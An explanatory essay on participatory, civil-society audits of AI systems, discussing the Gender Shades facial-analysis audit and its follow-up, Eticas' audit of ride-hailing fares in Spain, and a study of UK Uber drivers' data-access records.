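# Participatory audit and certification of AI systems by civil society

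## What audits and certificates are, and what it means for civil society to take part

In an AI audit, people separate from a system's builders check the system against stated expectations to hold someone to account. The expectations can come from a law, a technical specification, the vendor's own advertising or a community's idea of fair treatment. Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI*, define the practice as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, stress that an auditor compares what the product does with what someone has said it should do. This makes an audit narrower than an open-ended inquiry into a technology's effects on society, and it means that two honest auditors who start from different expectations can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

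Certification adds a public promise by a certifying body that a product, project or organisation meets a standard, which is a written set of requirements. The promise holds for a limited time. For organic food, for example, an inspector checks a farm against a rulebook, and a farm that passes may use the organic label until its certificate expires. Shoppers don't see the inspection, so they have to rely on the inspector. Many schemes therefore add accreditation, a check that the certifying or auditing body is itself competent and independent.

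Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities, unions, campaign groups and community associations. Affected people are those whose lives a system's decisions influence, whether or not they use it. An audit is participatory when affected people or other non-experts help decide what to test, do some of the testing or judge the results.

### From a written standard to someone acting on it

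A city council might buy software to screen claims for housing benefit. The software gives every claim a fraud-risk score, and a high score stops payment until an investigator has reviewed the file. The users are the council's staff. Claimants, their children and their landlords never use the software and may not know it exists, but they are affected when a stopped payment leaves the rent unpaid.

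Someone first has to write down what the tool ought to do. If the vendor does it alone, the standard may require only that the tool catch a certain share of fraudulent claims. A debt-advice charity would probably want more, such as a limit on the weeks an innocent claimant can go without money, or a letter that explains the delay in plain language. An auditor can fail a system only on something the standard covers, so a charity that joins after the drafting has already missed much of its chance to influence what the audit checks.

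The auditor then needs evidence, and the council and the vendor hold the best of it: the code, the scores and the outcomes of past investigations. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that auditors in all of them had some way to get confidential information, such as a right to enter premises or inspect records. Outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get similar access. A charity can partly make up for this through its clients, who can hand over decision letters, keep diaries of what happened to their claims, or describe the circumstances, such as a new baby or a split household, that seem to trigger an investigation.

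Suppose the records show that nine in ten of the claims the tool stops are honest. The next step is to judge whether that is tolerable. Statistics do not settle this question, and a finance officer may answer it differently from a mother who went five weeks without rent money. Claimants could hold votes on the panel that decides.

The result may then be published as a full report, a short summary or a certificate on the council's website, or it may not be published at all. Whoever controls the release can shape what people learn. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recounts how a consultancy audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. HireVue put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting the results. A charity can bargain for full publication before the work starts, or publish its own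 account.

Finally, someone has to act on the findings. The council may change the tool, suspend it or ignore the audit. Some audits end in a corrective action plan, which lists changes the organisation agrees to make by set dates. Claimants are well placed to notice when a deadline passes and the letters they receive haven't changed. A charity can also take the report to someone the council must answer to, such as a regulator or a judge.

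### Who hires the auditor

An audit by an outside body is contracted if the body has an agreement with the system's owner, and uncontracted if it doesn't. A contract tends to give auditors access to the system and the owner's attention, but it also gives the owner influence over who does the audit, what they examine and what the public is told. Auditors without a contract can publish what they like, but they may struggle to get the information they need. Journalists at ProPublica did an uncontracted audit of a tool that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants.

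Outside scrutiny is usually called "third-party audit", but people use the term both for audits that an outside body is engaged to perform and for audits by people with no contractual tie to the target. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reserve it for the second kind. *Outsider Oversight*, published the same year with Raji as first author, describes a conventional third-party audit as one that an ostensibly independent body is engaged to perform. One of its examples is a human rights assessment for which Facebook engaged a non-profit. The paper acknowledges that the terms are uncertain, and later papers still use them inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for "genuinely independent third parties" who would work under standardised terms of engagement with AI companies, whereas *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) applies the same label to researchers and civil society groups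 acting as watchdogs.

The ambiguity matters because the label has commercial value. Pymetrics, another hiring-software firm, marketed a study of its product as a peer-reviewed third-party audit. Researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it. Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than it is, and it can happen even when the audit method comes from civil society. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups according to the method of the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with where the company had got its face images.

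### Consulted, deciding jointly, in control

A charity that "took part" in an audit may have run it or may have filled in a questionnaire. The standard way to distinguish levels of participation comes from American urban policy. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power citizens have over the outcome. At the bottom are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use the process to "educate" or "cure" those who attend. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism because citizens may speak, or even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs, citizens bargain over decisions (partnership), hold most of the seats (delegated power) or run the programme (citizen control). One of her examples of misused consultation is a meeting in New Haven where officials asked for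 a show of hands on whether residents favoured a health clinic, which an observer suggested almost anyone would.

Three levels of participation are enough to describe audits. Claimants are *consulted* if the council's auditor holds a focus group with them and then decides herself what to write. They *decide jointly* if they have votes on what she tests and on whether the tool passes. They are *in control* if a claimants' association starts the audit, hires the statistician and owns the report. This last kind of audit is community-led and usually goes ahead without the system owner's help.

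Arnstein admitted that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) also separate what participants get to decide about from how they take part. Claimants who can veto the wording of a letter may have less influence than claimants whom the council only consults on whether to buy the software.

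### Why involve affected people at all

Delgado and colleagues identify two kinds of motive for participation: it may produce better results, and it may be right in itself.

The argument that participation improves results rests on local knowledge. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where local shops overcharged poor residents and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque. The plan became to bring credit institutions to the neighbourhood instead. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in policing software, whose makers pay attention to the police who use it but not to the neighbourhoods where they use it. Auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) said that participation helped them anticipate a broader range of harms. *Who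 Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites research in which ordinary users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that appear only in particular contexts.

Direct comparisons with conventional audits are harder to find. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at which 16 queer attendees of an AI conference examined four types of system with a checklist of harms. One group worried that a chatbot funded by advertising would show casino offers to someone who had confided a gambling problem. Another group thought a therapy chatbot for queer youth was risky, but conceded that it might be worth the risk for a person in an unsupportive home with no affirming therapist. Both points are sensible, and a purely technical test would be unlikely to raise the second. But Pranav and colleagues ran no conventional audit alongside the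 workshop, so they cannot say what experts would have missed, and their participants had technical AI backgrounds themselves.

Local knowledge also has a limit that better workshops will not remove. A claimant knows that her payment stopped, but she cannot tell from her own case whether the tool stops some groups' payments more often than others'. That requires comparing payment records across groups. Her knowledge is probably most useful for telling the auditor where to look.

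The argument from rights is that claimants should have a hand in judging the tool because they live with its decisions, even if the experts would have found every fault without them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 governmental, intergovernmental and civil society organisations. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation to rebalance decision power, and the same number recommended it to better understand a system's setting.

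Claimants already have a say because they elect the council, and Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that participatory exercises convened by private actors cannot replace democratic politics and should not aspire to. But an election every few years is a blunt way to judge one piece of scoring software, and an audit that claimants have helped to make gives voters and councillors information they can use to judge it.

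### Who gets asked, and who gets paid

Birhane and colleagues note that invitations to participate never reach everyone and typically miss the worst off, such as people with low literacy or no spare time. Recruitment practice does little to correct this. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers for *RelAItionship Building*. Most recruitment in the projects went through organisations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One used cold calls to avoid hearing from "the same people with the same interests", but cold calls often fail. Another said a colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without securing any collaboration.

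Those who do take part are often unpaid. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the person surveying her earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day". Auditing can also harm participants. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) compares them with content moderators and warns that the people best able to spot abusive outputs are often the targets of the abuse, and that repeated exposure may do them lasting psychological harm.

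Payment addresses some of this. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) want developers to recognise participation as work, ask for consent and offer compensation. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said the community organisation and its staff should be paid too.

How representative participants need to be depends on their role. One claimant's experience is enough to show that a failure exists, even if she is untypical, but it cannot show how common the failure is. A panel that delivers a verdict on behalf of all claimants needs some right to speak for them, and established organisations can supply part of that right. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests turning to civil society groups and ombudsmen (public mediators), who already act for affected people. This would also spare individuals some of the burden.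 The solution is imperfect because an advice charity, for example, mostly knows the people who come to it for help.

### Participation as decoration

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers use the presence of ordinary people to legitimise what they already planned to do. They observe that when cities require participation workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can become performances whose results the experts disregard. Arnstein reproduced a French student poster from 1968 that makes the same complaint by conjugating the verb "to participate" and replacing "they participate" with "they profit".

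The best reply is that outsiders can check for it. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a minimum record for any project that calls itself participatory: who took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence, and how their input turned into a decision. If a council cannot say which decisions its claimants' panel could influence or how the panel's input was used, the charity has good reason to doubt that the panel has any real influence. The charity can then decline to take part, which Birhane and colleagues count as a form of participation.

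### How common participation is

Kallina and colleagues read guidance and also surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems, asking most questions about one specific system each person had worked on. Respondents had involved typical end users in 58% of cases. Only 11% had involved affected people who do not use the system, though 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. The most common methods of involvement were prototype and usability tests, which usually come after management has decided what the system is for.

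The true shares may be even lower, because the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement and so probably attracted people who care about it. The sample was also mostly male and UK-based, and the questions were about development, so the results provide little direct evidence about audits.

Mushkani's atlas of 131 participatory AI projects contains only six participatory audits. The atlas is not a census, and it favours projects with English-language web pages. Participants also appear to have more power in the atlas than in the 80 research papers that Delgado and colleagues analysed. The largest group in the atlas, 39 projects, is community-led, whereas most of the papers describe projects that only consult people. Selection criteria probably explain much of the difference, since Mushkani includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, while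 Delgado and colleagues included papers that described their own approach as participatory.

### Finding, response and improvement

Audits produce information, but Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that accountability follows only if other people understand and use it. It helps to distinguish findings, responses and improvements. If the charity shows that the benefits tool stops payments to honest lone parents twice as often as to other honest claimants, that is a finding. If the council then apologises and has the vendor delete the field for marital status, that is a response. An improvement would be a measured fall in the number of honest lone parents who lose their rent money.

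Deleting the field may not reduce the number, because the software can infer much the same thing from how many adults are on the tenancy. If the number falls the next year, the audit may not be the reason, since the council could also have cut its fraud team. Telling the difference requires counts from before and after the audit, preferably also from a similar city that had no audit.

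## The Gender Shades audit of facial analysis, and how often outside audits lead to change

Few AI audits have error counts from both before and after the audit. The best-known exception is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as men or women. Each product made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. A second test fifteen months later found that all three had improved.

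### A test set of parliamentarians

Developers test facial analysis software on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled photographs. In 2017 the available benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark that was supposed to be geographically diverse, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of those women and still score above 95%.

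Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) where women hold a large share of the seats. Parliamentarians are public figures, and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. The portraits are also easy for the software to analyse because people face the camera with neutral or smiling expressions, so error rates on everyday snapshots would probably be higher.

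Three people, including the authors, labelled each face by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The authors preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. For sex, they used the same two labels as the products and acknowledged that these do not account for transgender people.

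The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft and IBM had large market shares, and including Face++ let the auditors check earlier findings that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each do better on people from their own region. The companies had not commissioned the audit, and the auditors had only the access open to any outside developer, though Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out.

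The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that a product labelled with the wrong sex.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The largest gap was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points between darker women and lighter men.

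An overall figure hides a gap like this because it is an average weighted by the size of each group. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the benchmark, so IBM's 34.7% error rate on them added 7.4 percentage points to its overall error. Darker-skinned men added another 3 points, and the two lighter-skinned groups together added less than 2, for a total error of 12.1%, or an accuracy of 87.9%. The same four error rates would have produced an overall error of only about 5% with the mix of people in IJB-A. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone still obscures the size of the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, both well below its rate for darker-skinned women.

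To test whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the 437 members included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. They found the same pattern there. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour by itself caused the errors. The products' training photographs may also have lacked the face shapes, or the ways of presenting as a woman, that are common among darker-skinned women.

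### The second test

The auditors borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the vendor time to respond before going public. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, along with a website, a video and an article in the *New York Times*.

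In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test on the companies' current products. They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women, in per cent, were:

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
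| IBM | yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | no | not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not measured | 31.4 |

IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about 190 days. The companies improved results for darker women without making them worse for everyone else, since overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. But every product still did worst on darker women.

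### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Many audits produce findings, and some of them prompt a response. Few people repeat an audit with the same photographs and measure to see whether the problem has shrunk, and fewer still add companies that the first audit left out.

It is reasonable to credit the audit, because the new versions appeared within months of the disclosure, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs, and accuracy improved most for the group the audit had singled out.

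The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, however. Nobody tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, so the selection was not random. The chief executive of Kairos had published an article about that audit, which makes the company a poor stand-in for one that faced no pressure. With five companies in total, a single product cycle at one of them could change the result. Randomised trials, which select at random who is scrutinised, avoid these problems, and researchers have run some on community monitoring outside AI.

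The companies also knew roughly what the test would be, so a product could improve on portraits of politicians without improving as much on other faces. The auditors had not shared the photographs by August 2018, but the 2018 paper explained how to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested its software on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM's score could mislead because it counted only answers to which the software assigned at least 99% confidence, which leaves out many of the hard cases.

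The audit probably sped up the repairs, at least at the two companies that cited it. No one knows how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### Repairs, side effects and withdrawals

Facial software does more than guess people's sex. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms that included verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, and African American women often had the highest rate. A false match can be far more serious than a wrong guess at someone's sex, for example when police are looking for a suspect. We can therefore infer little about the risk that worries people most from the improvement on the audited task.

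IBM responded to the audit partly by assembling a more diverse collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. This caused a new harm, because the people in the pictures had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

Within weeks of the mass protests for racial justice in June 2020, IBM shut down its facial recognition service and left the market. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress had passed a law, and Amazon announced a pause of at least a year on police use. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades well before then, including in a letter from Amazon shareholders and in another from civil rights groups to Axon, which sells equipment to police. But the companies acted only after the protests, more than two years after the audit. The audit seems to have given campaigners good evidence, but they needed much more than that to succeed.

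### An expert audit

Affected people, such as those police had searched for with facial recognition, had no formal role in Gender Shades. Two researchers chose the question, the standard and the companies. It was an expert audit with ties to the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded and that lists the follow-up among its research.

An audit that uses equal accuracy as its standard gives companies a reason to make their software better at analysing dark faces. Someone who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood might prefer that the police not have the software at all, and an accuracy test cannot record that preference. In a later version of their study, Raji and Buolamwini argued that the technology could still be abused even as the accuracy gaps close.

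### How typical was the outcome?

*AI auditing*, a survey by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), is the broadest attempt to find out how often audits lead to change. The researchers gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 by reading computing conference proceedings and searching two digital libraries, leaving out abstract studies of fairness. Some are about auditing as a practice. The survey also covers three law firms, three consultancies, two news organisations, six civil society groups and two government bodies. For each kind of auditor, the researchers searched audit reports and news stories for changes that followed the audits.

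The researchers conclude that only a subset of audits lead to accountability, and call effects such as product recalls, redesigns and new regulation "fairly uncommon". They give no percentage, and one would be hard to calculate from their material. The effects of most academic audits were unclear at publication, which doesn't mean there were none. The researchers also counted impact generously, including press coverage of a neglected harm, which is at best a step towards a response.

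Journalists have the best record of bringing about change. An investigation by The Markup, a technology news site, preceded the end of an algorithm for allocating donated livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups also have a good record, often through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, brought challenges that helped end a UK algorithm for grading school-leavers' exams and another for sorting visa applications. The results of audits by consultancies were mostly unclear. HireVue, a hiring-software firm, announced changes after an audit it had commissioned, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

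This ranking deserves some caution. The survey compares two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field with hundreds of ordinary conference papers, and prominent examples usually outperform the average. It also leaves out *Science*, *Nature* and the journals of economics and sociology, where some of the more influential academic audits may have appeared. When a group both investigated a system and sued over it, as in Idaho, it is difficult to tell how much the investigation would have achieved on its own.

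### What the effective audits had in common

Birhane, Steed and colleagues think an audit's choice of target and stated goal matter more than how it measures. Effective audits tended to name a particular company or agency and say what it should do. Academic audits often ended with the measurement, and only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms contained the word "accountability". Journalists and campaigners put more work into finding out how people were being harmed, publicising the results and organising pressure afterwards. Having a contract with the target seemed less important, since contracted auditors may fail to persuade the client to act and companies can ignore uncontracted ones.

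Gender Shades fits this description well. It named three competitors at once, so each had reason to fear falling behind the others. But it is not independent support for the survey's conclusions, because the survey cites the Gender Shades follow-up as evidence that specific audits work better, and Raji co-wrote both the survey and the follow-up. The survey also reached its conclusions by reading and comparing cases, without statistically testing which features predict success, so they are best treated as informed hypotheses.

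The survey describes auditors' relationships with affected people and with the audited company as among the strongest influences on an audit's impact, but its academic material contains few examples of participation to learn from. Participatory methods were most common in the 15 studies that looked beyond a single product to the communities and institutions around it, but only two of those studies' abstracts used the word "participatory".

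Some critics worry more that audits make things worse than that they achieve nothing. *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that officials can avoid further scrutiny by answering any later complaint with a completed audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for analysing DNA evidence, also warns of audit washing. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the UK data protection regulator's fine against TikTok over its use of children's data as a real sanction, but also repeats the warning that audits can reinforce existing imbalances of power.

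Bekavac and Mayer (2026) encountered that imbalance when they audited the recommendation code that the social media company X chose to publish. They found 13 places where the code depended on models, lists or settings that X had withheld. They also relay the criticism that audits document harms people already knew about, and that outsiders do the work while the audited company keeps the power to act. The first point applies only partly to Gender Shades, because earlier studies had looked at sex and race separately and missed how badly the products performed on darker-skinned women. The second applies fully, because when IBM's repaired product still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women, the auditors could only publish that result too.

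## Ride-hailing apps audited by drivers and community groups without the companies' help

Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis software using a set of portraits and the access available to any developer, but a driver who suspects that an app underpays him needs records of fares and waiting times that the company holds. Two audits of ride-hailing companies, one in Spain and one in the UK, were done without a contract with the companies and gathered evidence in different ways.

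### Fares on fifteen Spanish routes

Uber, Cabify and Bolt use algorithms to set fares in Spain, and raise them when demand exceeds the supply of cars. Eticas, a Barcelona-based group that audits algorithms, audited the three companies together with Taxi Project 2.0, an association that defends the taxi trade, and Observatorio TAS, which defends platform workers' interests. Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023) examines whether the algorithms keep the companies' prices aligned as a cartel would, whether drivers are penalised for lawful absences, and whether people in poorer neighbourhoods pay more.

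Taxi Project carried out the part of the audit on price-fixing itself, so the taxi trade had real control over that question. The trade also had a stake in the result, because taxis compete with the apps.

The auditors chose eight routes in Madrid and seven in Andalusia. Their software requested a price from each app on every route every ten minutes from 11 October 2021 to 11 January 2022, or about 13,000 prices per app and route if every request worked. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of apps' prices. A correlation of 1 means that two prices rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation between Uber and Bolt was 0.56 to 0.66 on five Madrid routes, but only 0.26 to 0.30 on the three that started at the airport. The correlation between Uber and Cabify was 0.40 to 0.46 on all seven Andalusian routes. Eticas concluded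 that the algorithms appeared to collude, probably because Bolt's and Cabify's followed Uber's.

The sample is large enough to show that prices moved together, but it can't show why. Rain or a Friday night raises demand on all the apps at once, so fares would rise at the same time even if the algorithms didn't use each other's prices. The auditors compared only the raw fares, though they could have removed the daily and weekly pattern first or checked whether Bolt's fares tended to change a few minutes after Uber's. Price levels also differed a lot. The average fare from Malaga airport to Puerto Banús was €84 with Uber, €65 with Cabify and €56 with Bolt, so a passenger could save a third by switching from Uber to Bolt.

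### Drivers' punishments and poorer neighbourhoods

For the labour question, Eticas interviewed an unstated number of Uber and Cabify drivers and the manager of a company that employs drivers and owns the car licences. One driver said that an algorithm can lock people out of the app for a day or indefinitely after too many cancellations. Another said that Cabify allows two cancellations in 24 hours, and screenshots showed that its app doesn't ask for a reason. Other screenshots showed that fleet managers can see the tip for each ride, although drivers' payslips combine tips with wages and bonuses. This evidence cannot show how many drivers these practices hurt.

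To compare neighbourhoods, Eticas first asked Uber passengers in Madrid to request their trip data from the company and donate it. Too few did, so it collected fares on only 20 routes, two in each of ten neighbourhoods in Madrid and Malaga, and compared the price per kilometre with local income. Prices tended to be lower in richer areas, with correlations of −0.11 for Uber, −0.27 for Bolt and −0.37 for Cabify.

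The report calls all three results statistically significant, but the sample is too small for that to be right. Even if income had no effect on fares, 20 routes would produce a correlation as strong as Cabify's about 11% of the time, and one as strong as Uber's more than half the time. Cabify's result also depends heavily on two routes in one poor part of Malaga, where it charged €12.48, compared with €4.50 to €5.80 on the other 18. The data justify a larger study, and the report calls this part exploratory.

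Eticas' web summary of the audit, *(Un)Fairness in Mobility*, is less careful than the full report. It states without qualification that the platforms engage in price-fixing and price discrimination. It also presents the claim that Uber keeps 40% of tips as a finding, but in the full report that figure is an allegation from an American lawsuit.

Eticas has since investigated whether ride-hailing apps serve Roma settlements worse than other places. There are almost no official records of where the settlements are, partly because many residents avoid government surveys. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, an organisation that has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own location data, which outside experts would have struggled to get any other way.

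Eticas reportedly found that a service was unavailable 27% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods. The strength of this evidence depends on how many ride requests it is based on and how often the same service was unavailable in other neighbourhoods equally far from the centre, since cars may be scarce on the edge of any city. The 2023 audit does not resolve this because it measured prices, not availability.

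### Eticas's method, step by step

Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, divide an audit into nine steps. The first six are planning.

1. Choose a system that worries the community, after a first check that outsiders can get evidence about it.
2. Study the setting, by interviewing people about what the system does to them and reading the relevant law and technical material.
3. Map everyone involved, from the developers to affected people who never use the system.
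4. Work out which data the auditors can lawfully obtain.
5. Build alliances with organisations that affected people already trust.
6. Design the study together, including its scope, questions, methods and timetable, and what the community will do with the results.
7. Collect the data, with written consent from anyone who supplies personal information.
8. Analyse the data. Auditors usually lead on the statistics and explain them, while community members help frame the questions and interpret the answers.
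9. Publish the findings with recommendations that the community can use to press developers, officials and lawmakers.

Under the nine-step method, auditors should plan a lawsuit or campaign from the start, which fits the finding by Birhane, Steed and colleagues that audits have more effect when someone organises pressure afterwards. But none of the steps involves measuring later whether the harm has fallen. The term "community-led" can also overstate the community's role, because when the evidence comes from scraping or from reading source code, the method gives community members the role of "an advisor and an observer".

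A 2026 guide, announced in Eticas' *Latest News*, builds on the group's 2023 manual and presents six cases from four countries. One of the group's best-known audits is of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Eticas describes it as the first audit of a criminal justice algorithm in Europe. The prisoners' rights organisation Iridia found interviewees and won their trust. Inmates were the people least aware of the tool, and prison staff said they didn't feel able to contradict its estimates. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also tested how well RisCanvi predicts reoffending, but had to use substitute data because so little about its results was public. In another audit, people with Down syndrome donated data through the organisation Cedown Jerez to test an insurer's software, which prices life insurance by estimating customers'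 age, weight and smoking habits from their faces.

### The records of 258 Uber drivers

Uber drivers in the UK had two complaints that could not be checked from the prices shown to passengers. The first was that Uber did not pay them for waiting. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for trips, but Uber still pays them only from when they accept a job until they drop off the passenger. The second was about Uber's share of the fare, which used to be fixed, first at 20% and later at 25%. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid.

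UK and EU data protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, makes these requests for drivers who authorise it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data from requests made for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

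Besides handing over files, the drivers steered the study towards Uber's share, waiting time and the effects of dynamic pricing. They called hourly pay with waiting time counted "the real line". Researchers regularly spent days in the organisation's office over two years, and took draft graphs to a session with 15 drivers. Drivers and organisers had a large say in what the researchers measured, while the researchers analysed the data and wrote the paper, so this comes closest to joint decision-making.

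### One fare worked through

One driver at the session recalled earning £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64, so Uber's share was 50%. At the old rate of 25%, Uber would have kept £16 and the driver would have received £48.

To repeat the sum across the records, the researchers had to match payments to trips by time, because Uber's files had no number linking the two. They used the full price before any passenger discount, whereas Uber subtracts discounts and charges such as tolls before calculating its share. If the £64 had included a £6 toll, Uber would count its cut as £26, not £32.

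Hourly pay depends on whether waiting counts as work. Suppose the driver waited 40 minutes for the job, then took an hour to reach the passenger and complete the trip. By Uber's definition, which excludes the waiting, he earned £32 an hour. If the waiting counts, he earned £32 in 100 minutes, or £19.20 an hour. He pays for fuel, insurance and repairs out of that.

### What changed after dynamic pricing

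The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The other rows compare trips before February 2022 with trips after February 2023, because the passenger's fare is missing from Uber's records for the year in between.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, waiting included | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
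| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per driver-hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber can truthfully say that its average share has not changed, although it now keeps more money. For example, if it takes nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £64 fare, its average share over the two trips is 25%, but it keeps £32 of the £74, or 43%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records, where Uber's share tended to be larger on higher fares. The 38% rise in what Uber kept per hour may be overstated, because Binns and colleagues do not describe it as adjusted for inflation and UK prices rose sharply between the two periods.

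Averages can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers looked at 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than among all drivers, but it is 8%, compared with 14% in the table. The discrepancy may be because they adjusted only one of the two comparisons for inflation.

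The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on a later year's. A score of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. Models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, but models trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, so much of the old pattern seems to have survived. Uber changed what some of its data fields meant in February 2022, which may partly explain the −54.

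The 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, may differ from the rest. This is a bigger concern than chance, because the data cover 1.5 million trips. People who sign up with a campaigning organisation are more likely to have had trouble with Uber, and the sample is somewhat younger than the trade as a whole. The records are good evidence of how Uber split these drivers' fares, but weaker evidence about the average British driver. They are weaker still as evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time.

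### Ways for outsiders to get evidence

Auditors can use test accounts, called sock puppets, to make the same request as different kinds of customer and compare the results. They can also scrape a website or app, which means using software to collect what it displays. The price study in Spain did both. These methods yield a lot of data without anyone's cooperation, but only about what the app shows a customer, so they could not have revealed how Uber splits a fare.

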